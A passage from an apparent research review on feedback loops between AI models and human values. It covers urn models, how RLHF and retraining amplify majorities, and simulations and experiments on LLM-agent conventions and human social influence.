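### Why early choices count most

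In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each kind, the first choice changes A's expected final share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. The thousandth choice changes it by about a twentieth of a percentage point if the earlier choices are split almost evenly. When the slope at an even split is above 1, the feedback also enlarges any lead the early choices produce.

For the power urn, Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite a theorem that gives the approximate probability of winning a close contest. With q = 2, a share of 51% has the following prospects:

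| Choices so far | A against B | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 to 49 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 510 to 490 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 5,100 to 4,900 | 99.97% |

The share is the same in every row, but chance is less likely to overturn a later lead. Franchini and Balzan describe the same pattern for the majority rule. After any finite number of choices, the process can still reach either attractor, but the probability of reaching the farther one falls exponentially as the number of choices grows.

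Deliberate correction also takes more choices as the record grows. Suppose the record follows the majority rule with p = 7/8 and has settled at 79% for A. Returning it to an even split takes about 5,800 extra B choices if it contains 10,000 choices, and about 580,000 if it contains a million. A developer who keeps all past data would therefore do better to check the first few thousand preferences carefully than to compensate for them later.

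One can estimate part of the urn function from the growth of the record. If A's share rises from 60% of 10,000 choices to 61% of 12,000, A's count has risen from 6,000 to 7,320. A therefore accounts for 1,320 of the 2,000 new choices, so G(0.6) is about 0.66. Franchini gives the general formula and notes that it recovers the function only at shares the record has passed through. Researchers have measured urn functions over a wider range of shares in experiments with people.

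### Records that forget

Chance eventually loses its influence in an urn because each choice becomes a smaller part of the record. This doesn't happen if the developer deletes old data. Suppose the record always contains M choices, and each new one replaces an old one picked at random. The urn function and its attractors stay the same, but every choice now moves the share by up to 1/M, however long the loop has been running. A series of unusual choices can move the share from one attractor to the other at any time.

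Such moves may be very rare. With the majority rule at p = 7/8 and M = 400, a standard approximation for random crossings between two attractors gives an average stay of roughly 5,000 turnovers of the record, where one turnover is M new choices. When M is 800, the average stay is about 600,000 turnovers, more than a hundred times as long. The choices of millions of independent people would therefore almost never cause a switch.

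But people's choices are not independent. A news story, or a new instruction to the people who rate a model's answers, can shift thousands of preferences at once, so a large data set may fluctuate as much as a much smaller one. Having several outcomes could therefore mean that the system stays near one for a long time and then moves to another, and a society that had kept the same values for decades might still change them.

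Forgetting also makes deliberate correction easier. In the record of 400 choices, about 180 consecutive B choices would bring A's share from 79% to 50%, however long the loop had run. A developer who keeps all the data makes early accidents permanent but protects the record against later ones. If the developer deletes old data, an accident in any year can change the outcome.

### Retraining without exploration

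In most of these urns, both values always have some chance of being chosen. But a developer who always trains the model to do what has worked best so far may stop trying one of them altogether. Computer scientists call this approach greedy because it exploits existing data and never explores.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites a classic example with two options that can each succeed or fail. The greedy method tries each option once and then always picks the one with the better average. Suppose frank answers satisfy 80% of users and tactful ones satisfy 60%. Both first attempts fail with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, and the result then depends on how the method breaks ties. The frank answer fails and the tactful one succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. In that case, the average for frankness is zero and the average for tact always stays above zero, so the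 model never gives a frank answer again. More data does not help, because all of it concerns tactful answers.

In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study greedy retraining when users also adapt to the model and their prompts do not fully reveal what they want. They concentrate on the favourable case in which the AI and its users have the same aims. The best result would be an optimal Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone and no other such state is better. They find that limited exploration can leave the system stable at a worse outcome, and that every instance of their model has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of this. In some instances, which are not just isolated special cases, the system converges to an outcome worse than its initial state.

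Writers and a model can share the same aims and still settle on the worse of two outcomes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Writers can show the model rough drafts or finished pieces, and the model can be frank or gentle. Frank comments on a rough draft are worth 1 to each side, gentle comments on a finished piece are worth 0.6, and the other combinations are worth nothing. If the first model is gentle, writers bring finished pieces. In the new data, gentle comments work best on the pieces people bring, so retraining keeps the model gentle. Both sides would gain from switching to rough drafts and frank comments, but only if they switched together.

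In the example with two options, giving a random answer 1% of the time would eventually reveal that users prefer frankness. But such occasional experiments would not change what the writers bring. If the model is frank a fraction f of the time, a rough draft is worth f on average and a finished piece is worth 0.6·(1 − f), so rough drafts are the better choice only when f is above 37.5%.

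## Measurements of how training reproduces or exaggerates a majority

The retraining response was taken as given in the feedback loops above, but in real models it depends on the training method. If 60% of people favour A, one method produces a model that favours A about 60% of the time, while another produces a model that almost always favours A.

### Imitation and preference training

A language model first learns to imitate human text by predicting the next word, and its training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the actual frequencies. If six in ten writers recommend frankness in some situation, an ideal imitator recommends it six times in ten, so m = x. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of match distributional pluralism, and notes that models trained only by imitation achieve it to some extent for the opinions in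 their training text. Developers can still lose the match when they run the model, because they often make its outputs less random by dividing the log-odds by a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60% lean becomes 69%.

Most chatbots then go through preference training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and this model gives each answer a score. Under the usual assumption, the difference between the scores of A and B is logit x. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same model before preference training. With two options, the developer maximizes

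m·logit x − β·D(m, m_ref)

Here m_ref is the reference model's lean, β is the strength of the penalty (no relation to the earlier uses of the letter) and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. As m rises, the reward grows at the rate logit x, and the penalty grows at the rate β·(logit m − logit m_ref). The best m is where the two rates are equal:

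logit m = logit m_ref + (1/β)·logit x

With a balanced reference model, the formula gives these leans:

| Public share x | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |

In the last cell, odds of 3 to 1 among people become odds of about 59,000 to 1 in the model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard preference training can amplify majorities by several orders of magnitude in this way. With no penalty, a 51% majority gets all of the output.

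Setting β to 1 copies the public share only if the reference model is balanced. If the reference model gives A 20% and 60% of the public supports A, the trained model gives A 27%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, conclude that the method is biased even when the reward model is perfect. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and found that the reference model usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability. But those were probabilities of particular wordings, and longer answers are less probable because they contain more words. A value can be expressed in many wordings, so a model's total lean between two values may be much less extreme.

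The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that the reward model has learned x correctly, and that there are only two options. Developers may stop training early, which leaves the model closer to the reference. Real answers can mention both values or avoid the question.

### A fixed or a moving reference

The calculations here are illustrations. Suppose people's uptake also follows a straight line in log-odds, logit x' = s + u·logit m, where s stands for every influence other than the model. Substituting the training formula gives

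logit x' = s + u·logit m_ref + (u/β)·logit x

This is the log-odds rule with a slope of u/β, so with a fixed reference the loop has one attractor when u is less than β. If u is 0.3, a penalty β of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.6 and a single stable outcome. A penalty of 0.1 gives a slope of 3, and with s = 0 and a balanced reference, a 52% majority grows to 56%, 67% and 90% over three rounds.

The developer might instead use each new model as the reference for the next. The model's lean then follows

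logit m' = (1 + u/β)·logit m + s/β

The slope is above 1 for any positive u, however strong the penalty, so the interior fixed point, where the public is evenly split, is unstable. The penalty only slows the divergence, as in the earlier example of a penalty on distance from the current model.

Instability at that point does not always produce two outcomes. If the model has no influence on people (u = 0) and 60% of them favour A, then with β = 1 the model's lean reaches 98% after ten rounds, the same as after one round with β = 0.1. Every starting model ends up there. A second outcome is possible only if the model can change which side has the majority. If u is 0.3 and 60% would favour A under a balanced model, the loop moves towards A when the first model's lean is above 21% and towards B when it is below. If 90% would favour A instead, the boundary falls below 0.1%, so almost any first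 model leads to A. A moving reference is therefore a concern mainly on questions that closely divide the public.

If the reference is halfway in log-odds between the original model and the latest one, the loop has one attractor when u is less than β/2. Real references probably lie somewhere between those two models, because even a developer who starts afresh each time trains the new model on web text, some of which comes from earlier models.

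### Training on majorities of known size

Measuring the retraining response directly requires training models on majorities of different sizes and comparing the results. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, did this with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as whether to put individual goals or the group first. They built preference data in which 55%, 75% or 100% of the choices favoured one end, and used RLHF to train a newer Llama model on each. The table shows how often the model gave the majority's answer the higher probability on questions held back from training. The figures average over training in both directions, so 50% means no overall shift.

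| Majority in the preference data | Strong penalty (β = 0.2) | Weak penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 47% | 70% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 100% | 52% | 92% |

With the strong penalty, the models mostly stayed on the side the untrained model had favoured, as one would expect from the m_ref term in the formula. With the weak penalty, they exaggerated both of the smaller majorities.

The weak-penalty column gives a rough estimate of the slope. Because the figures average over both directions, a 55% majority for B corresponds to 45% support for A and a lean of 30%. The lean therefore rises from 30% to 70% as support rises from 45% to 55%, a slope of about 4. If people moved by more than a quarter of a point for each point of lean, the loop gain near an even split would exceed 1. The response is flat between 75% and 100% support, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

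This estimate probably overstates the slope in deployed models. The penalty was extremely weak, and Dierking and colleagues ran each setting only once. Their score also records only which answer is more likely, so it treats a 51% probability of answer A the same as a 99% probability, which can make a gradual response look steep.

Much of the exaggeration came from the reward models. To create a 75% majority, the researchers flipped the preferred answer on a random quarter of the questions, so each question had only one recorded choice. The reward models generalized from the majority of questions to the rest and scored the majority's side higher on 83% to 100% of unseen questions, depending on the dimension, so most of the dissent had disappeared before the language model was trained. With a 55% majority, the reward models scored the majority's side higher on about two thirds of unseen questions,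 close to the 70% in the final models. Asking many people the same question might preserve more of the disagreement, because the reward model could then learn which questions divide people.

Training also affected models' answers on subjects that weren't in the training data. In a separate test, the researchers trained models by imitation on unanimous answers and left out every question about work and family. The models still chose the trained side on 99% of the questions about those two subjects. A majority view on travel plans could therefore affect a model's advice about families, which would connect feedback loops that seem to concern different questions.

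People who disagree with the majority can ask a model for another point of view, but imitation training made this less effective. Before the training, the Llama model followed instructions to take either side on 88% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so on 0.9%. The loss was smaller when the model wrote answers in its own words. When told to take the opposite side, it still leaned that way on average, though less than before. A short round of extra training, in which the model only had to identify which answer matched a given view, raised the multiple-choice figure to 95%, while the trained side remained the default on 90% of questions. A model can therefore favor one side by default and still give the other when asked.

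### Lopsided answers and unresponsive ones

Other researchers compare the answers of existing models with opinion surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that in 56.8% of the question-and-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, no answer had more than 60% support. Models asked directly put too much probability on one option in such cases. In one example, the most popular answer had only 30% support among people, but the model concentrated its probability on a single answer. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% probability.

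The result depends on how researchers measure it. They can ask a model to estimate in words how opinion divides, or they can read the probabilities it assigns to each answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that the estimates in words are distributed more like human opinion, while the probabilities reflect what the model would answer and tend to concentrate on one or two options. The probabilities are the better measure of a model's lean because most users ask for advice rather than an estimate of public opinion. A model may correctly estimate that the public is divided 60 to 40 and still give everyone the same advice.

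Lopsided answers alone do not show that the loop gain is high. If a model favours A 95% of the time whether 55% or 75% of people favour it, the model exaggerates both majorities, but the loop gain is zero because its answers do not change with public opinion. A comparison with a single survey cannot show how the answers change.

*PLURAL* (2026) describes models tuned to the values of different countries. Tuning moved each model towards its target country, but the models still differed much less than the countries do. They kept only about 18% of the real variation between countries when trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training without a separate reward model, and 30% when trained by imitation. So models can exaggerate the majority within a country and still respond too little to differences between countries. Such weak responses would lower the loop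 gain. They would also give different countries similar models, which could draw the countries' values together even if each country had its own model.

Models may lose some of this variation during preference training. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that models trained only by imitation reflect values across countries better than the same kind of models do after further training.

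### Training that keeps the proportions

*Diverse Preference Learning* traces the exaggeration to the penalty, which does two jobs at once. It rewards variety in the model's answers, and it rewards answers that the reference model finds likely. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. If β₁ is the weight on variety and β₂ the weight on the reference, the two-option formula becomes

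logit m = (β₂/β₁)·logit m_ref + (1/β₁)·logit x

Standard training has β₁ = β₂. With β₁ = 1 and a small β₂, the model nearly copies the public share even if the reference is lopsided. Using different weights also helps when each model becomes the next reference, because the loop has one attractor if u is less than β₁ − β₂. For example, with β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.5 and u = 0.3, the slope is 0.8 and there is one attractor.

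Xiao and colleagues derive the case β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, which removes the reference model. In theory this matches the reward model's preferences exactly, but in practice it produced unnatural text, so they matched proportions only among answers to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. They measured the average divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. The match was still poor, since a model that always gives one answer when the reward model is evenly split has a divergence of 0.69. The Llama model's answers also became more than twice as long, and its text somewhat less predictable.

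This method matches the reward model's preferences rather than the public's, so even a perfect match preserves the reward model's errors, such as turning a 75% majority into near unanimity in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues.

Dierking and colleagues propose that developers choose the proportions themselves. A developer might decide, for instance, that half of the answers to a certain kind of question should favour frankness, and add a second penalty for departing from that target. If q is the target and κ is the strength of the new penalty, then for two options

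logit m = (logit x + β·logit m_ref + κ·logit q)/(β + κ)

With β = 0.1, κ = 0.9 and a balanced target and reference, a 60% majority gives a lean of 60% instead of 98%. A fixed target anchors the loop, which has one attractor if u is less than β + κ. If the reference moves with each new model, the loop still has one attractor as long as u is less than κ.

This works only if the target stays fixed. If a developer resets the target to match the latest opinion poll, q equals x, and the slope of the retraining response in the example rises from 1 to 1.9. Following the polls would therefore make several stable outcomes more likely, even though it sounds more democratic. Proportional training (m = x) also does not resist drift in opinion, as in the unanchored loop from the introduction.

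Dierking and colleagues have so far tested the method in only two settings. They trained a model to favour one end of one cultural dimension while keeping a chosen mix on another, and used a second AI model to judge the answers. The mix moved closer to the target in both settings. *Demographic Pluralism* instead adjusts an existing model's answers when someone uses it. On questions without a clear majority, this moved probability from the top answer to others that people support. It made little difference on other questions.

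### Retraining on outputs that people select

People can also train a model by choosing among its outputs. An image generator may show several versions of a picture, and the ones users keep and post online can become training data for the next generator. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that repeating this process maximizes the average reward, even though nobody trains a reward model.

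Two options are enough to see how fast it works. Each round the model shows people two outputs, and they keep one. If both outputs express the same value, the choice makes no difference. If they differ, people keep A with probability x. The next model copies what they kept:

m' = m + (2x − 1)·m·(1 − m)

With x fixed at 0.6, a balanced model reaches 55% after one round and 89% after ten. If people could choose from an unlimited number of candidates, the model's odds would be multiplied by 1.5 every round, and it would reach 60% after one round and 98% after ten. Preference training with β = 1 and the latest model as the reference gives the same result. More candidates make the majority take over faster, but the minority eventually disappears in either case.

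In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allow people to disagree with one another and to choose inconsistently. Without any reference data, the model still converges on the outputs with the highest average appeal, provided that the first model sometimes produces them. So if preferences are fixed, there is only one outcome, apart from ties. But a tiny change in appeal can completely reverse that outcome, as when support for A falls from 50.1% to 49.9%. If the model can cause such a change, there may be several outcomes. Wei and colleagues, whose simulated users drifted towards the model, prove that any output can take over if it starts with a large enough lead and users can tell it apart from the others.

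#### How much reference data is enough

Zhao and colleagues also study a developer who mixes a fixed set of reference data into the training data. They prove that the loop is a contraction if the reference makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. That means more than half with two candidates and more than 90% with ten. It is not known whether the loop always converges with less. With unlimited candidates, however, they prove that any positive amount is enough under mild conditions, so the threshold may rise with K only because of the method of proof. In the two-option example with x = 0.6, a balanced reference that makes up only 10% of the data gives a single attractor, at 79%. With 50%, the attractor is at 55%.

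These results assume that people's preferences are fixed. Suppose instead that the public share moves 0.3 points for each point of model lean, and is 50% when the model is balanced. In the two-option example, there is then a single outcome only if the balanced reference makes up at least about 13% of the data with two candidates, or 23% with unlimited candidates. The requirement rises because having more candidates strengthens selection.

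Wei and colleagues prove that when preferences move, a unique outcome exists if selected outputs make up a small enough part of the data. Their condition is very strict. Even if users choose almost at random, more than five sixths of the data must be reference data. With the much more decisive users in their experiments, fewer than one item in ten billion could be a selected output. The run with 90% real photographs, described in the introduction, was stable with far more selected outputs than that, so it does not test the theorem's threshold. Wei and colleagues describe the threshold as based on worst-case constants.

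The content of the reference data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, although the simulated user initially preferred aeroplanes. With an evenly mixed reference that made up half of the data, the four classes missed this target, with shares between 5.9% and 7.7% after 20 rounds. A reference designed to protect them kept their shares between 8.4% and 11.3% while making up only a third of the data, at a similar estimated cost. For values, the equivalent would be to collect extra preferences from people with minority views, and somebody would have to decide which minorities to include.

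## Simulations with language-model agents

Training experiments measure only half of the feedback loop, but a simulation can run the whole loop many times if language models also stand in for the public.

### An authority that repeats what it reads

Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem on mutual trust appeared earlier, simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent holds a belief of fewer than ten words about a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. There were four topics:

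- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether Citizens United, a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis

In every round, another copy of the model plays an authority, which reads the agents' statements and replies with a statement. Each agent's prompt describes the authority as an expert and specifies how much to trust it, in phrases such as "moderately high trust". The agent then updates its belief. To score the beliefs, the researchers had one model pick two extreme statements on each topic, and GPT-4.1 placed every belief between them on a scale from 0 to 1.

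Diversity fell on all four topics over 200 rounds. Beliefs about Ginsburg began in two clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended tightly packed around 0.9. Every group finished near 0.9 or 0.1, and Qiu and colleagues describe this move to an extreme as robust across eight runs with different topics or starting beliefs.

A loop with one attractor would produce this convergence within a run just as well as a loop with two. Some topics ended near 0.9 and others near 0.1, but each topic has its own scale, so this difference isn't evidence of two attractors. To show two attractors, runs on the same topic would have to end at opposite extremes, and the finding that all eight became extreme doesn't show whether any did.

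Qiu and colleagues describe a group that began by strongly agreeing with a position and ended by strongly disagreeing with it, which points towards a single stable outcome. If the feedback only amplified the majority, the group would have stayed on its original side. The most likely explanation is a lean in GPT-4.1-Nano, the model behind both the agents and the authority. The prompt may also account for the extremes, since under it agents may not call the issue complex and must take an unambiguous stance. To test for a lean, each topic could be run twice, starting with 70% of agents on one side and then with 70% on the other. Both runs would end on the same side if the model has a strong lean, and on opposite sides if the feedback amplifies the majority.

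The researchers also tried simpler versions in which agents followed a statistical rule and only the authority was a language model. In one, beliefs about whether Barack Obama was a good president started around 0.5 and converged on 0.89. Again, a single run cannot show whether beliefs rose because of the authority's lean or because of chance early on.

Another early design did produce different end points. One hundred simulated users questioned a tutor about a shared list of 100 statements, then added new statements and reranked the list. After each round, the program deleted every statement ranked below 100th. Statements about research integrity took over the list in one run and statements about the thalamus, a part of the brain, in another, while no topic took over in the third. There is no obvious reason for a model to favour the thalamus, so the winning topic was probably due to chance.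 The takeovers stopped when the researchers stopped deleting statements, so they abandoned the design. A list of fixed length can lose its variety through random copying alone, as in the voter model, so the different end points are not evidence of several attractors either.

### Conventions from identical starts

Researchers studying conventions run an experiment many times from the same starting conditions. In the naming game, players meet in pairs and each tries to choose the same name as the other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play the game with ten letters as the names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents could see only their own last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group.

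Agents reached a group-wide convention with all four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Ashery and colleagues ran the game 20 to 40 times per model, and the agents always started with empty memories. Different letters won in different runs, but some won far more often than others.

This collective bias appeared even when single agents had none. In a game with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time on its first move, but most populations settled on M. After a match, the model nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. The difference between the letters emerged on the third move. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Asking one copy of a model for its preference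 would therefore not predict which convention a group adopts.

Group size also affects the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' choice probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate much larger populations. When GPT-4o chose between the words "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in small populations and every run in large ones. Early accidents can decide the result in a small group but average out in a large one. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

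All of these runs began with empty memories, and a large population follows almost the same path from there every time. The runs therefore show which basin contains that starting point, but not whether a large population has only one attractor. To find any other basin, researchers would have to start runs from a different state.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues first filled every agent's memory with one convention, then replaced some agents with a committed minority that always used the alternative. The rest of the population switched to the alternative when the minority exceeded a critical size, but not when it was smaller.

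A calculation shows why such a threshold is evidence of separate basins. Suppose a fraction c of the public always favours B, while everyone else follows the majority-of-three rule from the introduction:

x' = (1 − c)·(3x² − 2x³)

If everyone outside the committed minority starts by favouring A, support for A settles at 83% when c is 10% but falls to zero when c is 12%. The threshold is c = 1/9. In the anchored loop from the introduction, the same minorities cause no jump, and support for A settles at 51.7% when c is 10% and 50.2% when c is 12%. In the unanchored loop, which is the neutral case, any committed minority eventually wins, because each round multiplies support for A by 1 − c (x' = (1 − c)·x).

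A convention is an attractor if it survives a small minority committed to the other convention. If both conventions survive such a minority, there are two attractors with separate basins. If one collapses without any committed minority, only the other can be stable. The simulation has to run long enough, though, because a slow conversion can look like resistance. Ashery and colleagues allowed 30 rounds for most models.

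The smallest group of committed agents that could overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population. Overturning the strong convention, which agents usually settle on when they start with empty memories, took a larger group than overturning the weak one. With Llama 3.1, the weak convention collapsed without any committed agents.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured the thresholds in populations of 10,000 agents, using the choice probabilities from the study of group size. The table gives the median threshold across word pairs when any agent can meet any other, excluding cases where a convention collapsed by itself.

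| Model | Minority that overturns the strong convention | Minority that overturns the weak convention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

The weak convention typically survives opposition from a sizeable minority, except with Llama, even though populations of this size almost always choose the strong convention when they start without one. Repeated runs from that starting point would have missed the second stable outcome. Similarly, a feedback loop between human values and AI models might lead to the same outcome from every likely starting point and still have another stable outcome that only a large shock would reach.

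#### Who meets whom

The thresholds also depend on the network. In networks where a few agents had many contacts and most had few, Passaro and colleagues found a median critical minority of 16% when they placed the committed agents at random, 3% when they gave them the best-connected positions, and 35% when they gave them the worst-connected ones. An AI model that talks to millions of people is extremely well connected, so thresholds for randomly placed agents may be a poor guide to its influence.

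The network of contacts between agents can change the number of outcomes. Large Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each had four fixed contacts. The effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the contacts before every interaction. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", the same change of network reversed which word usually won. Measuring how one model responds to a majority would not predict either result without information about who meets whom.

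#### Replications with other models

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with 12 small open-weight models, and ten of them formed conventions. With five of the models, the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions he examined, always on the first name in a list that every agent saw in the same order. When each agent saw the names in a different order, agreement took longer, but these five still settled on the same name as before. The agents' shared preference for that name had already largely determined the result, so their agreement does not show that another name could have become the convention.

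Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical minority for seven models. It was 20% for two of them and at least 30% for the other five, compared with 21% to 25% in a well-known human experiment. In two more models, even a minority of 40% failed. The existence of a threshold is thus more consistent across models than its value.

A lack of consensus can also mislead, because a population that still disagrees when the experiment ends may just need more time. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the naming game with 150 agents and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. At a low sampling temperature, populations of the model Phi-3 still had about seven words in use after 90,000 interactions, because each agent had accumulated around 30 words to choose between. At a high temperature, the agents' vocabularies stayed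 small and the population converged much sooner.

### Passing a text along

In the telephone game, each player passes on a message from the previous player. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had six models play it with 20 human-written texts. They instructed the models to rephrase the text they received, take inspiration from it or continue it, and ran five 50-step chains for each combination of text, model and instruction. Software then scored each version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

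Toxicity soon fell almost to zero, so texts that started with different levels of toxicity ended with similar ones. When models only had to rephrase, however, the original spread of positive and negative texts largely survived, much as in the neutral case. More open-ended instructions gave the models' own tendencies more influence and made the texts converge more strongly.

Perez and colleagues measured this pull by fitting a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score. A slope of 0 means the initial score has no effect on the predicted final score, and a slope near 1 means initial differences persist. A linear rule has at most one attractor, so this method could not have found several. The fitted lines implied one attractor for each combination of model, instruction and property.

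That limitation matters because the positivity scores of both Llama 3 models split into two clusters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that initial scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, that every text ends at either −0.8 or 0.8, and that three quarters of the texts end on the side where they started. The fitted line then has a slope of 0.6 and implies a single attractor at 0, although no text ends there.

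Two clusters do not prove that there are two attractors, because a chain might keep moving between them. Showing two attractors would require checking that chains stay in the cluster they enter over a long run, since even a text that has stopped changing may not have settled. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a chain of 50 agents in which a story passed unchanged through some stretches and then changed again.

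### What carries over to people

Most of these populations consist of copies of one model. Their shared training makes agreement easier and can determine what they agree on, so the simulations of Qiu and colleagues are weaker evidence about a human public. Shared training is less of a problem for the finding of two stable conventions. A shared lean towards the strong convention should make the weak one harder to sustain, but for several models the weak one still persisted when a substantial minority used the strong one.

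However, the naming game rewards agents for agreeing, and people often get no such reward for sharing a value. A name is useless if nobody else uses it, but someone can go on preferring frankness in a society that prefers tact. The experiments therefore apply best to norms that people follow because others do, such as how blunt a colleague's feedback should be.

The agents also do not live through events. A war, an illness or a child's birth can change what a person values, but the agents in Qiu and colleagues' main simulation received only one another's statements and the authority's replies. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include new evidence alongside the authority. Such evidence could remove an attractor or push a population from one to another. The simulations can therefore show that a state is stable under their rules, but not how long a human society would stay in it.

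In the same simulation, the researchers set trust by instruction, so they chose how strongly people respond instead of measuring it. The result shows that a loop can erase disagreement when agents defer to a central source, but not whether people defer enough for this to happen.

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the instruction about trust. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, presenting an agent's description as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 runs that formed a convention from 90% to zero. With a small Llama model, describing the agents as self-interested raised the share from zero to 100%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites similar concerns about inconsistent and biased agents as a reason to use simple, explicit rules instead.

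The evidence is more direct for populations of AI agents. Ashery and colleagues explicitly do not treat their agents as substitutes for people, so their results do not depend on the agents resembling people. Groups of agents that work together could settle on different conventions from the same start, and a developer who tested only one agent, or ran a group only once, would not discover this.

None of these simulations retrained a model between rounds. The authority received the latest beliefs in its prompt, but its training stayed fixed, which could have limited how far its outputs drifted. In a real loop, retraining could shift the model itself along with the public's beliefs.

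## Experiments on how people respond to majorities and to AI

Only experiments can show how far people follow a majority or an AI, whereas a prompt can specify how much a simulated agent should trust an authority. Researchers have measured the urn function in people over a wide range of shares, mostly with quizzes and questions of taste. The uptake response to AI is much less certain because measurements rarely go beyond a single conversation.

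### A false lead that disappears

If people choose what is popular, an option that few would choose on their own could stay ahead because of an early lead. To test this, van de Rijt (*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, 2019) asked 5,068 people online to choose between two options on seven questions. Four were about taste, such as wallpaper and music. The others were a visual puzzle, a choice between film stars as presidential candidates and a choice between environmental proposals. Option A was always the one that fewer people chose when they saw no counts of earlier choices.

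One group saw true counts, which started from zero. A larger group saw counts that began with A falsely ahead by about 110 to 8 (93%) and then grew with each real choice. A third group saw the same false lead and had only limited exposure to the options, as described below. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose A.

| Question | No counts | True counts | False lead for A | False lead and limited exposure |
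|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38 | 37 | 38 | 42 |
| Wallpaper | 40 | 45 | 41 | 41 |
| Visual puzzle | 31 | 33 | 34 | 41 |
| Modern art | 38 | 44 | 40 | 35 |
| Music | 41 | 39 | 40 | 43 |
| Elections | 40 | 37 | 43 | 54 |
| Environmental proposals | 31 | 24 | 36 | 55 |

About half of the first hundred people who saw the false lead chose A. The next hundred chose it somewhat less often, and later participants preferred B on all seven questions. By the end, B was ahead in every count, even with the false choices included. This reversal was slow. If 40% of newcomers choose A, a lead of 100 shrinks by only 20 with every hundred choices, so it lasts for about 500 choices. Earlier experiments were too short to show a complete reversal.

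These figures give a rough slope for the urn function, which is how much a one-point increase in A's displayed share raises the next person's probability of choosing A. While the first hundred people were choosing, A's displayed share fell from 93% to about 73%, averaging about 80%, and about 50% of them chose A. In the group shown true counts, A's displayed share was about 37%, and 37% chose A. A difference of about 43 points in displayed share therefore produced a difference of about 13 points in choices, which gives a slope of about 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.05 from sampling alone.

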